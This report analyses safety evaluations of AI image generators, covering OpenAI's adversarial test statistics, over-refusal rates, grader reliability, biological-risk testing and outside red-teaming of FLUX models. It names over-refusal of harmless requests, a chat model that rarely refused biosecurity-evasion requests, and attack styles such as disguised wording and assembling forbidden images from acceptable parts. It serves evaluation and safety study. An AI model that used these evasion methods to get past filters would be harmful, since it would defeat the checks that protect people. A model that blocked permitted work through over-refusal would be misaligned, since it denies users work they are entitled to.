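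The thinking-mode figures are also less certain than the total of 6,944 images implies. The first run produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. Three images from one prompt provide less information than three from different prompts, because a disguise that works once will often work again. If the 464 violating images were independent, the 12.5% miss rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. If they carried only as much information as 150 independent images, the margin would be about 5 points. Even then, chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 12.5% and instant mode's 3.9%.

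### Images 2.5, category by category

In September 2026, OpenAI tested the two versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on the same set of adversarial prompts. It sorted the results into safe images, blocked requests and unsafe images that the user would have seen. Users would have seen an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0.

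The company also split the results by type of harm but didn't give the number of prompts in each category. The prompt counts below are therefore estimates, each being the smallest number that fits the category's percentages. For sexual content, the three models' unsafe rates were 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07%, which match one, two and four images out of 193. The other percentages in that category also fit 193 prompts. The same method gives 39 prompts for extremism, where a single image accounts for 2.56%. The estimates add up to slightly less than the total, so a few prompts may belong to no listed category.

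| Category | Prompts (estimated) | Blocked, Sunburst | Unsafe shown, Sunburst | Unsafe shown, Flare | Unsafe shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 555 | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 39 | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 265 | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
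| Political | 282 | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 118 | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 245 | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | about 914 | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All | about 3,112 | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

Some of the impressive changes are based on small counts. Sunburst's unsafe rate for sexual content is a quarter of Images 2.0's, but that is the difference between one unsafe image and four. The perfect score for extremism means no failures in 39 attempts, which would be unsurprising even if the true failure rate were as high as 7%.

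Sunburst also relied on the filters much more in some categories than in others. Only about one sexual prompt in ten led to a safe image, and the filters blocked nearly all the rest. For political prompts, the model made a safe image nine times in ten. The weakest category was wrongdoing, both violent and nonviolent. The filters blocked about 25 of these requests and let about 7 unsafe images through, so they stopped 78% of the requests that didn't end in a safe image. The figure for sexual content was above 99%, probably because nudity is easier to recognise than a diagram that explains a crime.

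An average can also hide differences in recall between the groups of people pictured. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not split recall by race or age, but the company did so for a separate classifier that detects CSAM. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that this classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. The filters on ChatGPT Images do a different job and may not have the same gap, but an overall recall figure would not reveal it if they did.

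### When is a difference between models more than luck?

OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which statisticians use to compare two systems on the same questions. The test counts only the prompts where one model showed an unsafe image and the other did not. If the models were equally safe, each would be equally likely to be the one that showed the unsafe image.

The exact version of the test calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For a split of 6 to 0 in either direction, the probability is about 3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but for 5 to 0 it is about 6%, which is not significant.

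Some categories were too small for the test to detect any reduction in unsafe images. For sexual content, Images 2.0 showed about four unsafe images. Even if Sunburst had shown none, a split that lopsided would occur by chance 12.5% of the time if the two models were equally safe. OpenAI describes the slightly worse results in some categories as "not statistically significant", which is true, but a real decline in safety could also easily go undetected with samples this small.

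None of the differences in unsafe images shown was statistically significant, including the overall one. If the totals were 51 for Images 2.0 and 34 for Sunburst, as the percentages suggest, then fewer than ten prompts got unsafe images from both models. Ten shared failures would have left 41 prompts that got unsafe images only from Images 2.0 and 24 only from Sunburst, a difference that is just significant. Most of Sunburst's failures therefore came from prompts that Images 2.0 had handled safely, so patching each prompt that got an unsafe image from the last model would leave most of the next model's failures in place.

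The significant results all concern how often the models made safe images or had requests blocked. For example, Sunburst's share of safe images for hateful content rose from 82.7% to 87.7%. Twelve of OpenAI's 60 comparisons were significant. OpenAI didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so about three would have been significant by chance if nothing had changed. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the new models turn more adversarial prompts into safe images, but weaker evidence that fewer unsafe images reach the user, although the totals suggest it.

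### Two scores for the same model

Images 2.0 has an unsafe rate of 0.87% in its own card and 1.64% in the card for Images 2.5. Both tests seem to have used about 3,112 prompts, so the rates correspond to 27 and about 51 unsafe images, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

OpenAI does not explain the difference. The company may have written harder prompts, made the grader stricter, revised its policies or changed the filters. It also counts differently in the two tables. The earlier one starts from images the model had generated, while the later one starts from prompts, including those the filters blocked without showing an image.

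Sunburst did better than Images 2.0 on the shared test, even though comparing the headline figures in their cards, 1.09% for Sunburst and 0.87% for Images 2.0, would make it look as if safety had declined. To show progress, a developer has to rerun the old model under the new conditions, as OpenAI did here.

### From a test rate to four billion images a week

OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people were making 4 billion images a week with its image models in November 2026, up from the more than 3 billion reported two months earlier in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Multiplying 4 billion by Sunburst's 1.09%, which gives about 44 million, would not give a valid estimate of the unsafe images made each week, because the 1.09% applies to prompts that OpenAI wrote to produce forbidden images, and most people ask for things like birthday cards and product photos. The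 1.09% also comes from an older model, and Images 2.6 has its own system card, which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists among its updates.

A better calculation would include the share of real requests that resemble the test prompts. The same failure rate would give about 44,000 unsafe images a week if that share were one in 1,000, but about 440 if it were one in 100,000. OpenAI does not report this share in its image cards, so nobody outside the company can tell which estimate is closer.

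This version still doesn't account for ordinary requests that produce a violating image by accident, or for people who want a forbidden image and can try again and share the prompts that worked. At 1.09% per attempt, someone making independent attempts of the same quality as OpenAI's would have an even chance of getting at least one unsafe image after about 63 tries, unless the company closed the account first.

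Developers could answer this question by measuring prevalence, the share of images shown to users in the live service that violate policy. To estimate it, a developer would take a random sample of those images, including ones that no filter had flagged, and have people label them. Rare violations make this difficult. If one image in 100,000 violates policy, a sample of a million contains about ten violations. An automatic grader that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable images would produce about 10,000 false alarms in the same sample. A developer can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from images that a classifier rates as likely violations, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

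OpenAI came closer to publishing such a figure during the 2022 preview of DALL·E 2, although it counted only flagged violations. OpenAI (2026) has published offline tests of its CSAM classifier and an "online evaluation", which usually means measurement on live traffic. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no equivalent.

### Blocking too much

Developers need to measure over-refusal, the blocking of acceptable requests, because a filter that blocks every request has perfect recall. Such a filter would also get a perfect score for unsafe images in the Images 2.5 tables, where OpenAI labels a higher share of blocked requests as better.

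Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the Images 2.5 card gives an over-refusal rate. In the Images 2.0 test, the grader judged 2,427 of the instant-mode images acceptable, and OpenAI could have provided a useful rate by reporting how many of those the filters would have blocked.

OpenAI published both kinds of error for GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. It tested the filters alone and then together with the chat model, which can refuse to pass on a request. The table below shows error rates calculated from OpenAI's figures, which give the share of results without each error.

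| Source of prompts | Safeguards | Unsafe output | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Outside testers | Filters and chat refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Written by software | Filters only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Written by software | Filters and chat refusals | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Realistic scenarios | Filters and chat refusals | 6.8% | 0.7% |

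On the outside testers' prompts, chat refusals reduced unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. The tradeoff was worse on software-written prompts, where unsafe output fell by 0.6 points and over-refusal rose by 6.9. Whether the extra refusals are worth it depends on the harm they prevent. Many people would accept refusing ten harmless cartoon requests to prevent one sexual image of a classmate, but not to prevent one slightly too gory image of a zombie.

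Chat refusals increased over-refusal most for violent, abusive and hateful imagery. On the 1,266 examples from human testing, they cut unsafe output in this category from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, over-refusal rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%. Violent imagery has many legitimate uses in games, history and news, so a system that filters requests by subject rather than purpose will refuse many acceptable ones.

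On the realistic scenarios, over-refusal almost vanished, but unsafe output was more common than on the outside testers' attacks, at 7.1% against 4.5% with filters only and 6.8% against 2.9% with chat refusals added. OpenAI doesn't explain the higher rates. Filters built against obvious attacks may do worse on plainly worded requests near the edge of the policy. The scenario prompts came from across OpenAI's safety categories, so they probably included many more risky requests than ordinary traffic does, and 6.8% can't be taken as the share of all ChatGPT images that broke the rules.

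One score in the same document shows that these percentages aren't simple counts of passes and failures. The human-written set has 25 examples for instructions for illicit activities, and their safety score is 0.999. In a simple count, one failure would give 0.96 and none would give 1. OpenAI may have averaged repeated runs or the grader's degrees of confidence, but it doesn't say.

### Choosing where a filter draws the line

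Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks an image. Lowering the threshold blocks more violating images but also more acceptable ones. To measure the second effect, developers use precision, the share of blocked images that were actually violating.

OpenAI tuned GPT-4o's classifier for uploaded photographs to label doubtful cases as children, because the product did not allow edits to realistic photographs of children. In a test on almost 4,000 images, the classifier caught about 1,080 of the 1,113 photorealistic images of children, a recall of 97%. It also wrongly labelled about 270 other images as photorealistic children, which gave it a precision of 80%. Some young-looking adults would therefore have been unable to edit their own pictures.

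Precision depends on how common the category is. About 28% of the test images showed photorealistic children. If the share among real uploads were 5% and the classifier made errors at the same rates, then in 1,000 uploads it would correctly flag about 48 of the 50 images of children and wrongly flag about 89 of the other 950. Its precision would fall to about 35%, meaning most of the images it flagged would be flagged wrongly.

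User complaints show where safeguards block legitimate images. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user in the lingerie and sleepwear business reported that the model had begun to reject product images it used to generate, and that text prompts with words such as "bikini" or "nightgown" also failed. Another developer was building a virtual try-on tool for shoppers, which worked for office wear and hiking gear but often failed for beachwear and sleepwear, even when the prompt explicitly ruled out sexualised images.

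A few complaints can't establish how often a filter is wrong, especially since people whose requests succeed have little reason to post. But the thread does point to a group of legitimate users that a general test could easily miss. If 1% of the acceptable prompts in a test involved swimwear, blocking every one of them would raise the over-refusal rate by at most one percentage point, but it would make the model useless to a swimwear shop.

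Researchers have begun to build public tests of whether safeguards also block harmless requests. *OVERT* (2025) contains 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, spread across nine categories, and 1,785 unsafe prompts. Running both sets on one model shows whether it achieves a high safety score by refusing harmless prompts too. The prompts are synthetic, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating how often real customers are refused.

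### How far to trust the grader

Every percentage in OpenAI's tables depends on an automatic grader, which can be wrong in either direction. Some of the 27 images that got past the filters in the Images 2.0 test may have been acceptable. More seriously, if the grader misses a violating image, the test counts it as safe.

If the grader wrongly passed even a small share of images, the count of unsafe images could be much too low. The grader passed 2,427 instant-mode images. If 1% of those violated policy and the filters had missed them too, the total would rise by 24, from 27 to 51. Filters and graders may well miss the same images. OpenAI acknowledges in the Images 2.5 card that its automatic labels may contain errors, but it gives no error rate.

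Taking ten judgements per image smooths out cases where the grader would answer differently from one run to the next, but it doesn't correct errors the grader repeats. A grader that consistently misreads a coded hate symbol as decoration will probably do so all ten times. In a related test, *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o to grade 400 written replies to prompts with images. Each grader's overall accuracy scores varied little across three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03. This suggests that random variation is not the main source of error, although individual verdicts may have flipped and cancelled out.

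The meaning of "consensus" also matters, and OpenAI does not define it. If the grader would call a borderline image violating 80% of the time, the image will count as violating in about 97% of tests when six votes out of ten are enough, but in only about 11% when all ten must agree.

Direct comparisons with people are the best evidence of how well automated graders work. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 mini with three human experts in judging whether generated images in 120 test cases respected a particular user's list of banned and permitted content. The model matched the experts' majority view 84.2% of the time, disagreeing in about 19 cases. It tended to be slightly stricter than the experts with ambiguous images.

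The researchers call this tendency desirable for safety work. Strictness is safer in a filter, but in a grader it can distort a measurement. A strict grader labels some acceptable images as violating, and if the filters correctly let those images through, their measured recall will be too low. An error rate of 16% is also large compared with a claim that fewer than 1% of images were unsafe, although newer graders running at high effort should do better than a small model from 2025.

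Much of the other research concerns written replies, not generated pictures, so its exact numbers don't transfer. It does help to explain where disagreement comes from. *MUSE* (2026) checked an automatic judge on a sample weighted toward difficult cases. It reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

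On a scale that corrects for chance, a score of 1 means the graders agree perfectly and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict. The correction matters when violations are rare, because two graders who each called 10% of images unsafe at random would still agree 82% of the time.

*MUSE* reports a kappa of 0.61 between the judge and the human labels on whether a reply had fully complied with a harmful request. Two people labelling the same replies reached 0.56. A single human labeler would not have been clearly better than the judge on this question, because people disagreed about what counted as full compliance. On an easier question, which did not require separating full from partial compliance, people agreed more with each other (0.69) than with the judge (0.57).

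Using several models is a stronger check than asking one model repeatedly, because models from different developers are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority vote of five models from five companies with that of three trained people on 500 replies. The two votes matched 92.2% of the time. Agreement was lowest on whether a reply was harmful, mainly where the harm was implicit.

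Different models can also disagree, as three safety classifiers in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) often did about the same request or reply. For images, the researchers had GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o label each one independently and kept only those on which the two agreed. This gives cleaner labels but removes many ambiguous images, which a filter is most likely to get wrong. If a filter were tested only on the remaining images, its score would overstate how well it works.

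## Can an image model add to risks such as biological weapons, and how is that tested?

A grader can usually recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, but a diagram that explains how to make a toxin is dangerous only if it is correct, and checking that takes an expert. OpenAI's tests suggest that an image model can sometimes draw such diagrams accurately. The image model probably adds little to what a chat model can already provide, so the larger worry is that safeguards designed for text will miss dangerous information in a picture.

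### Why better diagrams raised the question

Older image models garbled the labels in technical drawings, which made the drawings useless as instructions. GPT-4o's image generator, released in March 2025, could produce legible labels and use the chat model's knowledge. OpenAI recognised the risk that it could draw weapon schematics but ran no new severe-risk tests for the launch. It said in a footnote that its rules required none beyond those it had already run on GPT-4o.

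Image models kept getting better at making diagrams. In November 2025, Google DeepMind rated infographics from Gemini 3 Pro Image, with web search switched on, 181 points above those from OpenAI's GPT-Image 1. On the standard Elo scale, that gap means people would prefer Google's version about 74% of the time, though the raters may not have checked whether the infographics were accurate. In April 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, which has a thinking mode that searches the web, and reported testing the image model itself for severe risks.

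### What "High" means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for AI abilities that could contribute to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The next level, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model.

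The threshold depends on how much a person gains from the model, which researchers call uplift. An accurate drawing of a cell gives no uplift if textbooks already include one. Even a rough sketch could matter, though, if it gets a novice past a step where they would otherwise have given up.

The framework measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI therefore can't dismiss an image model's abilities by arguing that today's chat models offer the same help.

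### What one expert's judgement can show

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts for instructional images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess the images. The expert found that a limited number were accurate enough that they could help a novice with harmful tasks. OpenAI set its safeguards as if the model were rated High in biology.

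The finding is good evidence that the model could produce such images, since one accurate image would show that. It is weak evidence of how often the model did so, because OpenAI didn't disclose how many images it tested or how many worried the expert. Two images out of 20 and two out of 2,000 could both count as "limited cases".

One expert's opinion is weaker evidence of what a novice could do with the images. An expert may fill a gap in a diagram without noticing, and so overrate the diagram's value to a beginner. An expert may also dismiss a drawing as elementary when it would save a beginner weeks of reading. If several experts had judged the images separately, OpenAI could have reported how often they agreed.

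An uplift trial would answer the question more directly. Researchers would give one group of novices the image model and another group only ordinary references, then compare how well each group did on a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. But these trials are slow, and success at a harmless task is an imperfect guide to success at a dangerous one.

The expert's judgement was probably enough to justify OpenAI's decision to add safeguards. If the expert overestimated the danger, the main harm is that some biology teachers and researchers can't get diagrams they need. But the same method would have been a poor basis for leaving the safeguards out. Even if the expert had reviewed 50 images and found them all harmless, the true share of dangerous images could still have been nearly 6%.

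### Answering test questions inside a picture

For Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI took tests it already used for language models and had the image model answer them in pictures. Each picture had to contain a final answer and a scratchpad with the model's visible reasoning. OpenAI graded only the final answer, using the original test's criteria. Neither version of Images 2.5 reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

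The cybersecurity test was new. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had argued that image models posed no meaningful cyber risk because they can't create and run code in a way that would scale up attacks. But a picture can contain code that a person can copy out or a program can read. In September, OpenAI no longer applied the argument to cybersecurity and kept it only for AI self-improvement.

Using existing tests makes the results depend less on one person's opinion and lets OpenAI repeat the same tests with each release. The scratchpad also makes the results a fairer measure of the model's ability, since language models often do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps.

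Even so, the method probably underestimates the model's knowledge. The model scores a point only if it works out the answer and also draws it legibly. If it worked out 60% of the answers but drew only 90% of those correctly, it would score 54%. Drawing errors would affect long answers most, because one garbled number can make a procedure unusable. A picture also has much less room for reasoning than a language model has when it can write many pages before answering.

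Using the image as a scratchpad for reasoning may not help every image model equally. A model that generates an image piece by piece can use the reasoning it has already drawn when it gets to the answer. A diffusion model refines the whole picture at once, so its written reasoning may contribute little to the answer.

OpenAI could estimate how much ability the picture format hides by asking the same harmless biology questions to the image model, which would draw its answers, and to a related chat model, which would write them. If the chat model scored 80% and the image model 50%, the gap would include differences in knowledge as well as drawing errors. Asking the image model to copy out supplied answers would help separate these causes.

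Refusals can lower scores too, because a model that declines a dangerous question gets no credit even if it could have answered correctly. Testers therefore usually want a version with its safeguards removed. The Images 2.5 card doesn't specify whether OpenAI used such a version or which tests it ran. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists several tests that OpenAI might have used, including open-ended questions about laboratory protocols and a test of troubleshooting in virology.

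A written exam also doesn't test how well a model conveys information in pictures. A model could fail questions about a procedure and still draw a clear diagram of the equipment, particularly if the user supplied the facts. The result for Images 2.5 therefore doesn't overturn the expert's finding about Images 2.0. OpenAI describes the newer model's infographics as more accurate, but the model's card reports no second expert review. It also gives no scores, so readers can't tell how far the model fell short of High.

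These results may already be out of date because OpenAI says Images 2.6 can make GIFs. A test with only still pictures can't measure how much an animated demonstration would help a novice.

### What a picture adds to a capable chat model

Well before Images 2.0, OpenAI's chat models had reached the High level or come close enough that OpenAI treated them as High. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. A year later, it did the same for all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). By November, it was also testing its newest chat models for Critical biological capabilities, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that the card's discussion of biological capabilities runs from page 7 to page 22. The image cards cover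 the subject in a few paragraphs.

That difference in effort is reasonable if the chat model supplies most of the knowledge. A picture can still help a user, because some information is easier to follow in a labelled drawing than in a paragraph. More importantly, the chat model's knowledge can also reach the user through an image. A filter that checks only written replies will miss words drawn inside images, so images need their own check.

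A low score for the image model doesn't show that the whole product is equally limited. In thinking mode, a more capable reasoning model can research a subject, plan the diagram and pass the plan to the image model, which then only has to draw it accurately. Whether a dangerous diagram reaches the user depends on the reasoning model's refusals and on the filters.

A more informative test would have the complete product respond to the same tasks as a written reply, as text inside an image and as a labelled diagram. Experts could judge, with the safeguards off, whether the diagram adds anything to the written reply. Testers could also turn the safeguards on and count how many dangerous answers get through in each form. The Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards report no such comparison.

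Tests of chat models show why it helps to switch safeguards off one at a time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of several versions of OpenAI's flagship chat model. One early version, with the external filters disabled, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Versions with the full safeguards always refused them, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request even without the filters.

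### "Comparable" to an unpublished number

The safety model that checks requests and pictures for other violations also applies an image-specific version of OpenAI's biological safety policy. OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to check conversations afterwards, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. This later review matters because a series of requests can reveal an aim that no single picture does.

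OpenAI assembled 772 images in this risk category to test the safety model for Images 2.0. It reported that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its similar text filters, but gave no figures for the safety model or the text filters, so readers can't work out how many images the safety model missed.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's chat model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models on that test refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. These figures show how widely an image filter's performance could vary, but they describe whole systems responding to written prompts, so they don't show what share of dangerous images OpenAI's filter catches. A filter that caught 66% of 772 dangerous images would miss about 262, while one that caught 90% would miss about 77.

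The size of the test set doesn't explain the omission. If the filter caught 90% of 772 images unrelated to one another, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way. OpenAI may worry that exact figures would help attackers, but a single overall percentage reveals little about how to get past a filter. The company did publish the recall of its general image filters in the same document.

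The precision claim is also hard to interpret. If all 772 images broke the policy, every flag would have been correct and precision would have been 100%, so OpenAI must have included acceptable images or measured precision some other way. Without knowing the mix, readers can't tell how often the filter would block acceptable images, such as an ordinary diagram of a virus. OpenAI repeated the claim in the Images 2.5 card but left out the number of images.

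### Google relies on its test of the underlying model

Google DeepMind published no separate severe-risk result for Gemini 3 Pro Image. Its model card refers readers to the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, on which the image generator is based. OpenAI took much the same approach with GPT-4o in 2025.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the company's "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google found that the model gave accurate and occasionally actionable information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its instructions were generally not new, complete or detailed enough to significantly help people with low to medium resources.

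The cybersecurity results are more specific. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but it solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results met Google's alert threshold, an earlier warning point, but not the critical level. They give readers a rough sense of how close the model was to the critical level, which OpenAI's image cards don't provide.

There is a good argument for relying on the base model's result. If Gemini 3 Pro can't write complete instructions for a weapon, an image generator built on it is unlikely to draw them. A long technical answer is also easier to write than to draw, so a text test should usually come closer to the model's full ability than an image test.

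However, Gemini 3 Pro, the base model, produces only text. Google trained the image generator further, and tests of the base model can't show whether that training made diagrams more useful to a novice than the written answers. The base model's published safety evaluations also measure text replies, so they don't show whether Google's filters can recognise dangerous instructions inside an image.

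The argument also applies only while the base model stays below the critical level. Once a chat model can seriously help with a weapon, its test result is no longer evidence that the image generator attached to it is safe, and the developer has to test whether the image safeguards work.

Readers can't use the published results to rank OpenAI's and Google's image models on biological risk. For its image models, OpenAI has published one expert's finding and reported a pass on tests it didn't name. Google's published result is for a model that doesn't make images. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare even for general-purpose models, because their methods, baselines and reporting differ.

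## Who tests image models from outside, and what have they found?

Developers choose their own prompts, graders and rules, so readers can rarely use their results to compare different companies' models. An outside tester can run the same prompts on several models. The most detailed published example comes from Black Forest Labs, which hired the trust-and-safety company Cinder to attack its FLUX.2 models and competing models. FLUX.2 did much better than the others, but Black Forest Labs paid for the comparison, published only relative rates, and didn't measure how well the safety training holds up when users retrain the model.

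### Who pays and who publishes

External evaluation is testing by people who don't work for the developer, whether or not the developer pays them. The usual arrangements vary widely by type of tester.

| Tester | Who usually pays | What the tester can use | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid firms | The developer | Unreleased checkpoints | Mostly the developer |
| Individual experts | The developer | An unreleased model or product | Mostly the developer |
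| Child-protection charities | Members and donors | Rarely an unreleased model | The charity |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | The institute, often after consulting the developer |
| Academics | Universities and research funders | Released models | The academics |

Outside firms hired by a developer can test early versions of a model that other outsiders cannot access. Alice, formerly called ActiveFence, tested early checkpoints of Black Forest Labs' FLUX that had not yet gone through safety training. Alice's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026) reports that its specialists wrote hundreds of adversarial prompts and found that these checkpoints could produce deepfakes, sexually explicit images and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). An older version of the case study, published under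 the ActiveFence name, adds that every round of testing found critical risks. Neither version gives a failure rate from before or after Black Forest Labs retrained the model. Both are marketing material, and a client is unlikely to approve a case study that makes its product look dangerous.

Alice has the opposite incentive when it tests models for itself, because it sells protection and benefits from alarming results. In November 2026, it announced that it had run 1,510 adversarial prompts on 14 image models for its ViSAFE Bench and that half of all outputs were unsafe. OpenAI has reported far lower rates, around 1%, but the two companies used different prompts and may have counted failures differently.

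Alice also warns that high refusal rates hid unsafe images. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts and makes unsafe images for 15 of the other 20. Only 15% of the prompts lead to unsafe images, but 75% of the images it makes are unsafe. A developer would prefer to advertise the lower figure.

Individual experts usually work on the developer's terms. When OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it promised to pay participants and warned that projects often involve non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI itself told the public what outside researchers had found in DALL·E 2 and what the bioweapons expert had concluded about Images 2.0. The public would probably learn that an expert disagreed with a decision to release only if OpenAI disclosed it. Some outside testers do publish their own reports, as SecureBio did on OpenAI's chat models.

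Child-protection charities may not test a model, even when its developer calls them partners. In March 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) announced that Black Forest Labs had become a member. Membership gives the company access to tools such as a list of more than 2.7 million hashes, digital fingerprints that identify known abuse images. A developer can use the list to remove those images from its training data, but can't use it to find out what the finished model will generate. The announcement doesn't mention any testing of FLUX, the company's image model.

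Thorn, an American child-protection non-profit, publishes progress reports on AI companies' safety commitments. The reports make it easier to hold companies to their promises, but they include the companies' own accounts of what they have done, which are not independent test results.

### Have government institutes tested an image model?

There is no public evidence that the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested an image model before its release. Both have tested language models before release, including OpenAI's o1, which they tested jointly in 2024 under their earlier names.

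Either institute could have tested an image model without announcing it. But Black Forest Labs reports no official test of FLUX.2, though it would have good reason to mention one. It names NIST, the US standards institute that houses the American centre, and Ofcom, the British regulator, only as sources of the good practice it follows.

The gap may partly reflect the institutes' priorities. Their published work on language models focuses on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where an image model probably adds little to a chat model. Image models matter much more for abuse imagery, but testing for it raises legal problems that testing programming ability doesn't.

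### What academics can test

Academics usually have no contract with the developer, so the developer can't stop them from publishing an unflattering result. But they normally have to wait until the model is public. With a hosted model, they can only test the combination of model and filters the company offers that day, and may not know whether the model or a filter blocked a request.

Ma, Wang and colleagues, from Fudan University and three other institutions, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 for *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026). They found that the models did relatively well in regulated categories of visual risk, but failed more easily when prompts were adversarial or ambiguous. Testing only with plainly worded requests would have missed much of that weakness.

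Academics have more control when testing open-weight models, because they can run them without the developer's filters and repeat the test exactly. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built a set of risky prompts at Tianjin University and ran it on eight open-source image models. A model can get a good safety score simply because the test prompts are weak. Many prompts in older collections were poor at drawing out harmful images, which is partly why the team built a new set.

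Outside researchers also need to know which safeguards they are testing. In an interview published by CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, researcher Cretu says that many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well those measures work. She wants companies to test their safeguards against realistic adversaries and share the results. Black Forest Labs has done more of this than most developers of open-weight image models.

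### The 21 checkpoints of FLUX.1 Kontext

In 2025, Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Kontext, a family of models that generate and edit images. Outside testers had examined 21 checkpoints of two versions, the hosted [pro] and the open-weight [dev]. According to NVIDIA's page for the model, the testers tried to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), both with text alone and with uploaded images.

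Testing so many checkpoints helps a developer find out which training step caused a problem, whereas testing only the final version would reveal the problem but not its source. For example, training that makes a model better at preserving faces could also make it better at producing a recognisable nude.

Black Forest Labs then commissioned a final test of the versions it proposed to release. It concluded that both had "very high resilience" and that [dev] resisted attacks better than similar open-weight models. On that basis, it offered [pro] through its service and released the weights of [dev] under a non-commercial licence.

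The account doesn't name the testers or the competing models, or give the number of prompts or any failure rates. Alice says it tested FLUX across several releases, so it may have done some of this testing, but neither company says which ones.

The result for [dev] mattered more because people who downloaded it could switch off its filters. On its own service, Black Forest Labs blocked CSAM and NCII with filters from the company Hive, and developers who built on that service couldn't adjust or remove them.

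### How Cinder tested FLUX.2

The company published much more for FLUX.2. Cinder tested each of the five open-weight models before its release. The largest, FLUX.2 [dev], has 32 billion parameters, or weights. The other four belong to the [klein] series and have between 4 and 9 billion. Black Forest Labs made them by distillation, which trains a smaller or faster model to imitate a larger one.

Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints, including versions from before, during and after distillation. This was sensible because distillation trains a small model on examples of a large model's behaviour, and the small model may gain the large model's skill at drawing people without its resistance to a rare kind of attack.

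The final test of FLUX.2 [dev] used about 2,800 prompts, and the comparison published after the [klein] models were ready covered about 3,800. Black Forest Labs says that testers used text alone, text with one uploaded image, and text with several uploaded images. Testers made some requests openly. In others, they disguised the wording, hid the request in an innocent-looking context or tried to build a forbidden picture from acceptable parts.

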